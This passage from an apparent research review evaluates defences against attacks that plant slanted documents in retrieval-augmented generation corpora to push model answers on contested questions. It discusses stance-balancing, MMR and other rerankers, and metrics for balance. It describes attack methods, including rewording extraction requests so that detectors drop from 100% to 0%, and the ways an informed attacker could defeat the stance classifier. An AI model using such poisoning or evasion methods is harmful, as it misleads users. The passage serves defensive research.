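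Much of this apparent harm came from string matching. When the researchers read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim in order to question or reject it. A judge model that checked for endorsement counted 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it. A plain warning about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

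TrustRAG's effect on ordinary answers is unclear. On 200 clean questions, the judge couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 for the undefended system. A defence can reduce attack success by making answers vague.

The same four runs would clear up an ambiguity in OMSR. Chen and colleagues define OMSR against the answer without an attack, which leaves unclear whether the defence should be on or off for that answer. Suppose a clean system gives 25 con, 50 neutral and 25 pro answers to 100 questions, and a safeguard makes every answer neutral, with or without an attack. Compared with the undefended clean run, 25 answers have moved towards pro, so an attack meant to push answers towards pro appears to have an OMSR of 25%. Compared with the defended clean run, no answers have moved, so OMSR is zero. Signed ASV is zero in both comparisons, although the safeguard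 has changed half of the answers.

Chance also limits how far a defence can lower OMSR, because Chen and colleagues measured an OMSR of 7% to 10% in repeated clean runs. The 13% that remained for hidden instructions under RobustRAG is four topics, one or two more than chance produced, so it's unclear from this test whether the attack still had any effect. FlippedRAG's 40% to 47% is far above the clean-run range. Even an OMSR of 10% wouldn't show that answers had returned to their clean distribution, because OMSR doesn't count movement away from the target.

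### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks not designed to overcome the defence being tested. DiscourseFlip is a partial exception, because Gong and colleagues designed it to get around protected topics. Of these tests, the one against the topic safeguard therefore comes closest to measuring a defence on contested questions when the attacker expects it.

Chen and colleagues give a small example of how much rewording an attacker's requests can reduce detection. Their attacker first gets the system to repeat the passages it has retrieved, and an operator could try to detect such requests. Two detectors caught 90% and 100% of the original requests, but 10% and 0% after the researchers reworded them.

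*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tests its own defence, RAGDefender, on factual questions against attackers who know how it works. Attacks succeeded 5%, 8% and 12% of the time in three tests. Under similar conditions, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 73% to 80% of the time, compared with 5% or less in RobustRAG's original tests. The number of planted passages may explain part of the gap, because RobustRAG needs most of the context to be genuine. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own defence than a rival's, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

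Tests without an informed attacker are still common. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests its factual attack against five defences, including paraphrasing, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, but doesn't assume that the attacker knows which one is in use. It also scores success by string match, so an answer that rejects the planted claim can count as a success.

To test a defence properly, an evaluator should let the attacker prepare new documents with the defence switched on, keep the attack budget the same, and report results for the old and new documents separately. For text filters and fact-checkers, true documents without triggers are already a demanding test.

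## Testing a defence that balances the retrieved evidence

Yang and colleagues' defence sits between the retriever and the generator. It sorts the retrieved documents by stance and passes on equal numbers from each side. They balance the documents instead of trying to find those that are true but one-sided, because such documents are hard to detect.

### From 50 retrieved documents to five

For each question, the retriever returns its top 50 documents. A classifier labels the first 20 as pro, con or neutral, and the defence then fills five places:

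1. It takes the two highest-ranked pro documents, the two highest-ranked con documents and the highest-ranked neutral one from the top 20.
2. If any stance is short, it looks for more documents of that stance at ranks 21 to 50.
3. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their stance.

The generator receives these five documents along with a warning that one position may be over-represented and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side fairly.

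Suppose an attacker has planted two con documents on genetic testing, and the ranking begins con (planted), con (planted), pro, con, con, neutral, con, pro. Without the defence, the generator receives four con documents and one pro. With it, the generator receives the documents at ranks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, which still include both planted documents but now include two pro documents instead of one.

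The experiments had a similar result. With seven pro documents planted per topic, the defence reduced the average number of planted documents in the context only from 1.743 to 1.181, so the attacker still supplied much of the evidence for its own side.

The defence depends on the classifier, a 355-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa. It had already been trained to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, a task that resembles stance labelling. Yang and colleagues trained it further on 1,898 labelled documents. They split the 42 topics into six groups and tested on each group in turn, training on the other five each time, so the classifier never saw a test topic in training.

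On these unseen topics it had an average F1 score of 0.889 over the three labels, and it labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. Neutral documents were the easiest to label (F1 of 0.973, against 0.856 for pro and 0.848 for con), perhaps partly because they all came from Wikipedia while the others came from ProCon. Most mistakes confused pro with con. These are the worst mistakes for this defence, because a mislabelled document takes a place meant for the other side.

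Small error rates also add up over a context. If each of four pro or con documents has a 90.5% chance of being labelled correctly, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.905^4$, or 33%. In the experiments, 30.5% of contexts contained a mislabelled document when the planted documents were pro, and 23.3% did when they were con.

### Four conditions and a distance from zero

The defence has two parts, so Yang and colleagues tested each part alone and both together. The table gives the stance scores when the attacker plants seven documents per topic and Claude Opus 4.8 generates the answers. The last column is the distance between the pro and con scores, which measures how much the answers still depend on the side the attacker took.

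| Condition | Documents | Instruction | Score, pro planted | Score, con planted | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Top five | No | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.698 |
| Instruction only | Top five | Yes | +0.256 | -0.291 | 0.547 |
| Balancing only | Two pro, two con, one neutral | No | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |
| Full defence | Two pro, two con, one neutral | Yes | +0.024 | +0.019 | 0.005 |

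On its own, balancing the retrieved evidence removed 84% of the distance between the two attacks, while the instruction alone removed 22%. With five planted documents per topic, the figures were 99% and 28%. An instruction can make the generator more cautious about a one-sided context, but it can't add the arguments that context leaves out.

Balancing the retrieved documents alone still left a clear pro lean of +0.153 (95% interval +0.057 to +0.249). Misclassified documents explain little of this lean, because the score was +0.137 even on questions where the classifier had labelled all five documents correctly. Adding the instruction lowered the score to +0.024.

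Yang and colleagues' main measure of the defence is the fall in the stance score's distance from zero:

$$|s_{\text{no defence}}|-|s_{\text{full defence}}|$$

Whether zero is the right goal is a separate matter, taken up in the next section, but the measure also has two statistical quirks.

Measuring a defence by how much it reduces the score's distance from zero penalises overshooting. With seven con documents planted, the score on the questions answered in both runs moved from -0.332 to +0.019, a change of 0.351, but its distance from zero fell by only 0.313. A defence that moved a score from -0.3 to +0.3 would show no improvement on this measure, which is sensible if the aim is balance.

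It also tends to understate how well an effective defence works. When the true score is zero, chance variation in either direction can only increase the measured distance, which makes the intervals lopsided. For two pro documents, the estimated fall is 0.106, and its interval extends 0.144 below the estimate but only 0.075 above it.

### Results at four attack budgets

| Planted per topic | No defence | Balancing only | Full defence | Fall in distance from zero, with 95% interval |
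|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pro (6.4%) | +0.115 | +0.043 | -0.005 | 0.106 (-0.038 to 0.181) |
| 4 pro (11.9%) | +0.230 | +0.086 | +0.014 | 0.216 (0.081 to 0.300) |
| 5 pro (14.4%) | +0.297 | +0.053 | -0.005 | 0.293 (0.139 to 0.383) |
| 7 pro (18.9%) | +0.373 | +0.153 | +0.024 | 0.350 (0.211 to 0.447) |
| 2 con (6.4%) | -0.129 | +0.010 | -0.019 | 0.111 (-0.015 to 0.205) |
| 4 con (11.9%) | -0.197 | +0.024 | -0.024 | 0.173 (0.048 to 0.262) |
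| 5 con (14.4%) | -0.234 | +0.048 | -0.034 | 0.203 (0.082 to 0.295) |
| 7 con (18.9%) | -0.325 | +0.038 | +0.019 | 0.313 (0.153 to 0.411) |

With the full defence, every score was within 0.034 of zero, and all eight intervals included zero. The scores also no longer rose with the attack budget, at least up to seven documents. These results are strong evidence that the defence works against this attack.

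The exceptions are the two smallest budgets, with two planted documents per topic, where both intervals for the fall include zero and the Holm-adjusted p-values are 0.176. The defence may work just as well at these budgets, but such a small attack leaves little skew to remove. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a study would need about twice as many topics for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more still after Holm's adjustment.

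### Four other generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the heaviest attack with four other generators, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the scores with the full defence; the scores without any defence are in the earlier comparison of generators.

| Generator | Pro planted, with 95% interval | Con planted, with 95% interval | Distance between them, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
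| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.063 (0.000 to 0.126) | -0.034 (-0.088 to 0.024) | 0.794, 0.097 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.045 (0.010 to 0.082) | +0.019 (-0.014 to 0.053) | 0.413, 0.026 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.053 (0.005 to 0.110) | -0.005 (-0.043 to 0.033) | 0.788, 0.058 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.058 (0.010 to 0.106) | +0.043 (-0.014 to 0.100) | 0.809, 0.015 |

The defence removed at least 88% of the score's distance from zero for every generator, without any change to the model. The fall was clear in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma with con documents, where the distance fell by 0.081 (interval -0.021 to 0.179). Gemma's undefended score there was only -0.095, so the distance had little room to fall.

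A small pro lean remained in all four models when the planted documents were pro. Yang and colleagues suggest it could come from the generators' own leanings, the judge's scoring or differences in style between the two sets of planted documents. They tested these models only with no defence and with the full defence, so the results don't show how much the instruction contributed.

A score near zero can come from answers that are nearly all neutral or from pro and con answers that cancel out. Cancelling answers give a wider interval. Gemma's interval of about ±0.036 with pro documents suggests that roughly 93% of its answers were neutral. Claude's intervals with the full defence were more than twice as wide, so it probably still took a side on many questions.

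### Random selection, diversity reranking and the count of planted documents

Balancing might work simply because it replaces some of the top five documents, whichever ones it picks. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared it with two other ways of choosing five documents from the same top 20, all without the added instruction. One was a random draw. The other was maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard method for avoiding repetition in search results. MMR picks documents one at a time. If $q$ is the question and $S$ the set already chosen, it next takes the document $d$ with the highest value of

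$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)$$

so a document scores well if it matches the question and differs from those already chosen. Yang and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight ($\lambda=0.5$).

| Selection | Planted documents in context, pro / con | Score, pro planted | Score, con planted | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.743 / 1.424 | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.698 |
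| Random | 1.267 / 1.152 | +0.330 | -0.234 | 0.564 |
| MMR | 1.048 / 0.900 | +0.197 | -0.148 | 0.345 |
| Balancing | 1.181 / 0.986 | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |

Balancing clearly beat random selection, whether the planted documents were pro or con. It also beat MMR by 0.187 (95% interval 0.071 to 0.311) when the planted documents were con. When they were pro, the difference of 0.043 between balancing and MMR could easily be due to chance.

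MMR let in fewer planted documents than balancing did, but when the planted documents were con, it left almost four times as much skew. The number of planted documents doesn't reflect the stances of the other documents in the context. Suppose two contexts of five documents each contain one planted con document. If the other four are two genuine con documents, one pro and one neutral, con documents outnumber pro documents three to one. If they are one genuine con document, two pro and one neutral, there are two documents on each side.

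This is the likely explanation, but confirming it would require the stances of the documents that MMR chose, which Yang and colleagues don't report. Part of the advantage may also come from searching deeper, because balancing could go down to rank 50 when it had too few documents for a stance, and MMR could not. An evaluator could find out by giving both methods the same 50 documents.

Another weakness of MMR is that it may reject one of two opposing documents as a repetition, because such documents often share vocabulary (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*).

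*Epistemic Bias Injection* gives independent evidence that the count can mislead. With five or ten planted passages per question, MMR and similar rerankers cut the share of planted passages that got through by a factor of nearly five. But the reported ratios imply that MMR reduced the shift in answers by only about a third. The second figure is an average that also covers attacks with a single planted passage, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

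### When evidence is missing or the classifier misreads it

The defence needs at least one neutral document and two documents on each side within the top 50. It found no neutral document in 10 of 420 cases (210 questions under two attacks), all on the same two topics.

One of these questions was "Is it wise to sell birth control OTC?" The top 20 documents were 11 pro and nine con, and the search down to rank 50 found no neutral ones. The defence filled the empty place by rank and passed three pro and two con documents to the model. All five were genuine and correctly labelled, and the one planted document in the undefended context was no longer included, but the answer was still pro. An operator could avoid the extra pro document by leaving the fifth place empty. It is unclear whether that would have changed the answer, since the model may favour over-the-counter sale anyway.

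Misread documents are a more serious problem. On electronic voting machines, the candidate documents included eight pro, seven con and five neutral, enough for a balanced context. But the classifier labelled two planted pro documents as con because they condemned online voting. The defence gave them the two con places, so the context was evenly balanced according to the labels, but the generator actually received four pro documents, one neutral and no con. All four pro documents were planted, one more than without the defence.

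An average can hide errors like this. With seven con documents planted, balancing alone gave a score of +0.038, which looks close to ideal. But answers to the 49 questions with a misread document leaned con, as the attacker intended, by 0.143, while answers to the other 160 leaned pro by 0.094. The difference between the groups is 0.237 (interval 0.015 to 0.459). It was the only clear difference of the six that Yang and colleagues tested, so it may be partly luck, and questions with misread documents may differ in other ways. With the full defence, the difference shrank to 0.132 and was no longer clear.

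An evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of the selected documents, since the classifier's own counts can't reveal its mistakes.

### Added time and quality without an attack

The defence makes no extra calls to a large language model. Labelling 20 documents took a median of 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 954 on an ordinary processor. These times are 1.5% and 16% of the 5.9 seconds that Claude Opus 4.8 took to write an answer. Labelling all 50 documents took 338 and 3,848 milliseconds respectively. If a faster model answered in one second, labelling 20 documents would add 9% to the response time on a graphics processor and nearly double it without one. The operator also needs labelled documents to train the classifier, and these times exclude the work of obtaining them.

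When nothing was planted, the defence improved relevance as well as the argument coverage reported earlier. GPT-5.4, which didn't know which system had written each answer, rated relevance at 4.88 out of 5 with the defence and 4.72 without it. Scores for support from sources fell by 0.02 and for accuracy by 0.03, both well within chance variation. Two people who rated 50 of the answer pairs gave the defended answers higher average scores on all four qualities, though some differences were as small as 0.02.

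These ratings show no sign of harm on contested questions. The gains are less certain, because the reused clean answers may come from a different version of the model. The test included no questions with a settled answer. Applying the quota to every question would sometimes give two of the five places to a position with little support, so a real system would need to recognise contested questions.

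### What the attack left untested

All the tests used English documents, one retriever and questions from ProCon. The planted documents were written by a model and were unusually uniform in length, while ProCon passages run to 361 words. Longer or more varied text might be harder to classify.

The attacker also knew nothing of the defence. The quota limits how many documents each side gets in the context, but not the quality of their arguments. An informed attacker might plant weak arguments for the opposing side, slanted text that reads as neutral, or more documents like those the classifier mislabelled on the topic of voting machines. Any of these could produce a context that is balanced according to its labels but still favours the attacker. The defence has not been tested against such an attacker, so the near-zero scores apply only to attackers who don't expect it.

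### Searching for each side separately

Yang and colleagues balance the documents that an ordinary search returns, but those documents can already be one-sided. *MULTI3IR* (2026) found that the top 20 documents for open-ended questions came mostly from a single perspective. Searching once for each perspective and taking results from each list in turn gave a much more even set, so the collection did contain documents from other perspectives that the ordinary search had left out.

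The wording of the question also matters. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) used statements for or against a position as search queries, and the results leaned towards the statement's side. *DIVERGE* (2026) uses this kind of effect by having a language model write search queries for particular viewpoints. That should help when a stance is scarce, but it requires extra model calls, which Yang and colleagues avoid.

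Another option is to train the retriever to recognise stance. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well retrievers find arguments that support or attack a claim. The best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time. Training on pairs of opposing arguments cut this to 2%.

The trained model became worse at matching the topic. On another test set, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding a standard reranker undid most of the gain and brought stance errors back up to 35.3%. An operator who balances the evidence before reranking it should therefore check the stances again afterwards.

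### Other targets for balance

A fixed quota gives both sides equal space whatever the corpus contains. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, instead match the retrieved documents to the spread of opinion in the corpus. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which for ordered categories is

$$W_1=\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big|F_P(s_i)-F_Q(s_i)\big|\,\Delta s$$

where $F_P(s_i)$ and $F_Q(s_i)$ are the shares of documents at or below category $s_i$ in the context and in the target, $m$ is the number of categories and $\Delta s$ the step between them. With con, neutral and pro one step apart, replacing one of five con documents with a pro one moves the distribution by 0.4, and replacing it with a neutral one moves it by 0.2.

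On hotel reviews, this method cut the distance from 13.60 to 2.76 on a scale with steps of 10, while MMR cut it to 8.67. Its effect on the answers was less decisive. A panel of five judge models preferred the method's answers to those from ordinary retrieval in 51 of 156 comparisons and preferred the ordinary ones in eight. The other 97 were ties.

Matching the corpus works well for summarising reviews, but after a stance attack the matched context would keep some of the shift in stance that the attack caused. A context that matched the ProCon documents after Yang and colleagues' heaviest pro attack would be 58% pro, with an average stance of about +0.16. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a biased corpus, though an operator can supply a different target, such as survey results. The target could also be a count taken from a trusted earlier copy of the corpus.

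Equal evidence may not produce balanced answers either, because the generator can have a leaning of its own. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made four models choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to political questions. They describe the average leaning of the answers as

$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k}w_pE_p+L$$

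where $E_p$ is the average leaning of the documents in position $p$, $w_p$ is the weight the model gives that position and $L$ is the leaning that remains when the documents are balanced. If every $E_p$ is zero, $R$ equals $L$. Equal numbers on each side aren't quite enough to make the sum zero, because a model may give more weight to the documents it reads first.

The method, FARO, estimates the weights for each model and then chooses which side's document to put in each position so that the predicted $R$ is close to zero. With five documents in the context, it moved Qwen 2.5's score from -0.42 (liberal) to -0.04 and Llama 3.1's from -0.25 to +0.04. It hardly changed Gemma 2's score (-0.135 to -0.13). Without FARO, Gemma 2 had refused a third of the questions, and the score counts those refusals as zero.

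Setting up FARO takes a lot of computation. Estimating the weights for five positions required 48,600 answers per model, from 243 arrangements for each of 200 questions. FARO also balances a model's answers by skewing the evidence, supplying more or better-placed evidence for the side the model leans against.

The defence in *Epistemic Bias Injection* aims instead to return answers to the stance they had before the attack. It assumes that planted passages match the question more closely than genuine ones, so it finds the similarity level at which the stances of the passages above and below differ most, then discards every passage above it. Some level always has the largest difference, so the filter removes passages even when nobody has planted any. Without an attack, the share of relevant passages retrieved fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The filter also added 465 milliseconds per question.

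| Design | How it selects evidence | Target | Tested against planted documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed quota for each stance | Equal sides in the context | Yes |
| *Epistemic Bias Injection* | Discards the closest matches if their stance stands out | The stance before the attack | Yes |
| Thakur and colleagues | Matches a distribution of opinion | The corpus, or a target from outside | No |
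| Zhao and colleagues | Chooses a side for each position | No leaning in the answers | No |
| Sparacino and colleagues | Searches for each stance separately | The requested stance | No |

The published scores for these designs aren't comparable, because each study used its own questions, documents and measure. A direct comparison would use the same generator and judge for every design, and give each one the same documents retrieved from a clean corpus, a corpus with planted pro documents and a corpus with planted con documents. The difference between a design's scores on the pro and con corpora would then show how much influence the attacker keeps, whatever target the design aims for.

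## Deciding whether balance has been restored

A defence can bring the stance score close to zero and still leave answers that few people would call balanced. An evaluator might want any of these results:

- a mean stance score of zero over the whole set of questions
- the answers that the system gave before the attack
- arguments from both sides in every answer
- answers that follow the weight of evidence, even when it favours one side

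Suppose an attack has pushed a system towards pro answers, and the operator switches on a defence. The table shows five hypothetical ways the defended system might then answer.

| Defended answers | Mean of zero | Clean answers restored | Both sides in each answer | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts disagree" every time, with no arguments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pro on half the topics and con on the rest, with one side's arguments | Yes | No | No | Only by luck |
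| The same as in the clean run, which leaned pro and often gave one side | No | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Two arguments for each side and no verdict, even on whether vaccines cause autism | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both sides' arguments, with a verdict where the evidence supports one | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

Zero is a natural target for ProCon questions because the site's documents split almost evenly between the two sides, but not for a corpus that leans one way for good reason.

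### What a score of zero can hide

A system that gives 210 neutral answers has a stance score of zero. So does a system that gives 105 pro and 105 con answers, because (105 - 105)/210 = 0. An evaluator can distinguish the two systems by also reporting $u$, the share of answers that take a side, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. If $s$ is the stance score, the pro share is $(u+s)/2$ and the con share is $(u-s)/2$.

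With seven pro documents planted per topic, Yang and colleagues report a defended score of +0.024 over 206 answers, which means five more pro answers than con. Five pro answers and 201 neutral ones would give this score, but so would 105 pro, 100 con and one neutral. If the answers were independent, the width of the interval would imply about 47 pro, 42 con and 117 neutral. With con documents planted, the same calculation gives 31 pro, 27 con and 150 neutral. Correlation between answers on the same topic also widens the interval, so the system probably took sides less often than these estimates suggest. Reporting the actual pro, con and neutral counts would show how often it did.

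Opposite biases on different topics can also cancel out. A system that always answers pro on 21 topics and con on the other 21 has a mean score of zero, but its mean absolute topic score is 1. Chance also raises the mean absolute score, so it should be compared with the score from a clean run.

Averages can also understate an attack's effect. Gong and colleagues designed DiscourseFlip to skip questions whose clean answers already match the target stance, so the shift is concentrated in the remaining questions and looks smaller when averaged over the full set.

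### Recovery measured against the clean run

If the goal is to undo the attack, the baseline should be the clean score. Recovery is the share of the attack's shift that the defence removes:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{attacked}}-s_{\text{defended}}}{s_{\text{attacked}}-s_{\text{clean}}}$$

Yang and colleagues' clean score was +0.043. At a poisoning share of 18.9%, recovery with pro documents planted is

$$\frac{0.373-0.024}{0.373-0.043}=\frac{0.349}{0.330}\approx 106\%$$

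and with con documents planted it is

$$\frac{-0.325-0.019}{-0.325-0.043}=\frac{-0.344}{-0.368}\approx 93\%$$

The defence overshoots slightly in the pro case and falls slightly short in the con case. With zero as the baseline instead, the pattern reverses, with recovery of 94% for pro and 106% for con. The next table gives recovery against the clean score at all four budgets.

| Planted per topic | Recovery, pro planted | Recovery, con planted |
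|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167% | 64% |
| 4 | 116% | 72% |
| 5 | 119% | 72% |
| 7 | 106% | 93% |

The pro figures are all above 100% and the con figures all below it because all eight defended scores are lower than the clean score of +0.043. The defence pulled answers towards zero, as its designers intended, and slightly past the clean score. The figures in the top row are extreme because the shift caused by the attack, which is the divisor, was small. Two pro documents moved the score by only 0.072, and the defence moved it back by 0.120.

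These percentages also depend heavily on the clean score, which comes from reused answers. If the true clean score were 0.1 lower, recovery at the largest budget would be 81% for pro and 128% for con. If it were 0.1 higher, the figures would be 152% and 74%. Plain differences between scores are steadier, and they can separate two effects if the evaluator also runs the defence with nothing planted:

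$$s_{\text{attacked, on}}-s_{\text{clean, off}}=\big(s_{\text{attacked, on}}-s_{\text{clean, on}}\big)+\big(s_{\text{clean, on}}-s_{\text{clean, off}}\big)$$

Here "on" and "off" refer to the defence. The difference between the two scores with the defence on is the residual skew, the part of the attack's effect that the defence doesn't remove. The difference between the two clean scores is the defence's own effect on ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues' clean score with the defence on was +0.033. With pro documents planted, the total change of -0.019 therefore consists of -0.009 from the attack and -0.010 from the defence. With con documents, the total of -0.024 consists of -0.014 from the attack and -0.010 from the defence. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

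The mean can match the clean run's even when individual answers differ. To check individual answers, an evaluator can count the questions whose label differs from the clean run and compare that count with the one from a repeated clean run. If repetition alone changes 15% of the labels and the defended run changes 40%, the defended system is answering differently from the clean one. A balancing defence could easily fail this test because it replaces documents even when nobody has planted any, but that is a fault only if the operator wanted the old answers back.

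### When an interval includes zero

All eight intervals for the defended conditions in Yang and colleagues' main experiment include zero. Yang and colleagues state that this doesn't establish balance, and that they specified no equivalence margin for their clean comparison. An interval that includes zero shows only that the study didn't detect a lean, and a very small study would usually miss one even in a badly slanted system.

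Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest lean that would still be acceptable. The data must then rule out two possibilities:

$$s\le-\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\ge+\Delta$$

If each test uses the usual 5% level, the system passes when the 90% interval for its score lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. In the table, the 95% interval must fit, which is a stricter rule. The table uses published intervals for the full defence and an illustrative margin of 0.1.

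| Generator and planted documents | 95% interval | Includes zero? | Within ±0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 7 pro | -0.067 to +0.113 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 7 con | -0.049 to +0.095 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5 con | -0.119 to +0.049 | Yes | No |
| Gemma-4-31B, 7 pro | +0.010 to +0.082 | No | Yes |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B, 7 pro | +0.010 to +0.106 | No | No |

Gemma passes because its pro lean, though detectable, is small enough. Claude has no detectable lean with seven pro documents, but it fails because the data can't rule out a lean above 0.1. Under the 90% rule, Claude's interval would run from about -0.05 to +0.10, with its upper end almost exactly on the margin. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether a model passes, so the evaluator should choose it in advance.

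The same test works for differences. The defence's change to clean answers has a 95% interval of -0.077 to +0.092, so it passes at a margin of 0.1.

A margin of 0.1 may be too generous. Over 210 questions it allows 21 more pro answers than con, and it is larger than the shift of 0.072 that two pro documents per topic caused without any defence. Anyone who regards that attack as harmful needs a smaller margin, which requires more topics. If the true score is zero and answers vary as much as Claude's did with seven pro documents, an 80% chance of passing under the 90% rule requires about 76 topics at a margin of 0.1 and about 300 at 0.05, which is several times as many as ProCon has.

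### Checking each answer for both sides

An answer labelled neutral may contain no arguments at all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets a more demanding standard called Overton pluralism, under which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into two measures. If $H$ is the set of viewpoints that people actually support or consider defensible, and $M$ is the set in the model's answer, then

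$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many arguments as possible, including ones that nobody holds. Suppose the list for regulating genetic testing has three arguments on each side. An answer that gives two from each side, plus one that nobody holds, has a coverage of 4/6 (67%) and a validity of 4/5 (80%).

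For stance attacks, coverage and validity together aren't enough. An answer that gives all three pro arguments and nothing else has 50% coverage and 100% validity, yet is completely one-sided. The evaluator should compute coverage separately for each side and report the lower figure, which is zero for this answer and 67% for the previous example.

The judge's instructions can reverse the result. The OP-Bench benchmark originally had the judge decide whether a single user would feel that the whole answer represented their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this wording often favours an answer with one stance over one with several. The revised wording, which is the right one for a test of balance, asks whether the answer includes at least one perspective that matches the user's.

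Answers that include more views can also appear less neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that viewpoint coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A cautious, middle-of-the-road answer may look neutral because it leaves out the arguments that people on each side care about.

### Questions with lopsided evidence

An equal quota is justified only if both sides deserve equal space. When the evidence is lopsided, equal space produces false balance, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists as a form of bias that favours the fringe view. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes the problem to applying balance to verifiable facts as well as opinions.

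A recent case is the US president's September 2025 warning about paracetamol in pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, criticises news coverage that presented the warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides. If a user asked a RAG system about the warning, a defence with a fixed quota would search for two documents supporting it and give them as much space as the rebuttals.

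Adjusting the quota doesn't solve the problem when the context is small. About 97% of scientific reports support the view that humans are warming the climate, according to research cited in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016). With two documents for each side, the other 3% would get half of the places reserved for pro and con, about 17 times their share. Even one document out of five would give them 20%. The answer therefore has to state the weight of evidence in words.

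Such a statement may not be enough. Koehler showed participants how many experts on a real panel of film critics or economists took each side of an issue. Participants who also read one comment from each side distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus, even though they had seen the full count. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about a third less likely to see a consensus on the uncontroversial issues.

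Other experiments are more encouraging. Northwestern University (2022) describes a study by Imundo and Rapp in which emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight that participants gave to climate change deniers. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) likewise found that describing how expert opinion is divided can reduce some of the uncertainty caused by conflicting claims. These results are compatible with Koehler's, because a statement of consensus can help readers even if the paired comments undo part of its effect.

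The number of speakers on each side may matter less than one would expect. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, had 887 people watch a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. They found no evidence that five advocates against one denier protected viewers better than three against three. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the deniers' influence. If readers of RAG answers react similarly, changing the ratio of documents would do less than an explicit warning. Nobody has tested this, and Schmid and colleagues caution that their result may hold only for highly educated people such as students.

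Settled questions also distort the stance score. Suppose 20 of 210 questions have a well-established pro answer. A system that gets those right and splits evenly between pro and con on the other 190 scores 20/210, or +0.095. A defence that brought this score to zero by making the 20 correct answers neutral would make the system less accurate. The evaluator should mark such questions before the test, leave them out of the stance score, and check them for accuracy.

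Those accuracy checks need a fine scale. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models drift towards false balance when a user is sceptical of science. A judge using a scale from 0 to 3 recorded almost no change. Continuous measures showed that none of the models drifted towards false balance, and that Llama asserted the consensus about three times as much under pressure. The pressure came from the user, so the result doesn't show how a model behaves when it receives documents for a weak position because of a quota.

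### Even-handedness and its critics

Many disputes combine questions of fact, such as how often genetic tests give false results, with questions of values, such as how much risk the state should let people take. An answer can state the error rate plainly and still present both sides of the argument about regulating the tests.

The main arguments for even-handedness are trust and respect for the user. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to help users form their own judgements if it makes a better case for one side. Anthropic wants Claude to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate on every topic. That rule would exclude a fixed quota of perspectives on settled questions.

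Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how readers react. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the approval that an answer $y$ receives from the two sides. The researchers first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side at no cost with the other. From the remaining set $P$, they choose the one with the most equal approval:

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P}\,|a_1(y)-a_2(y)|$$

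In one study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with a paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued their own side. Balance therefore reduced approval only slightly on average, but on abortion it reduced approval among conservatives by 26 percentage points. A few readers rejected the format itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

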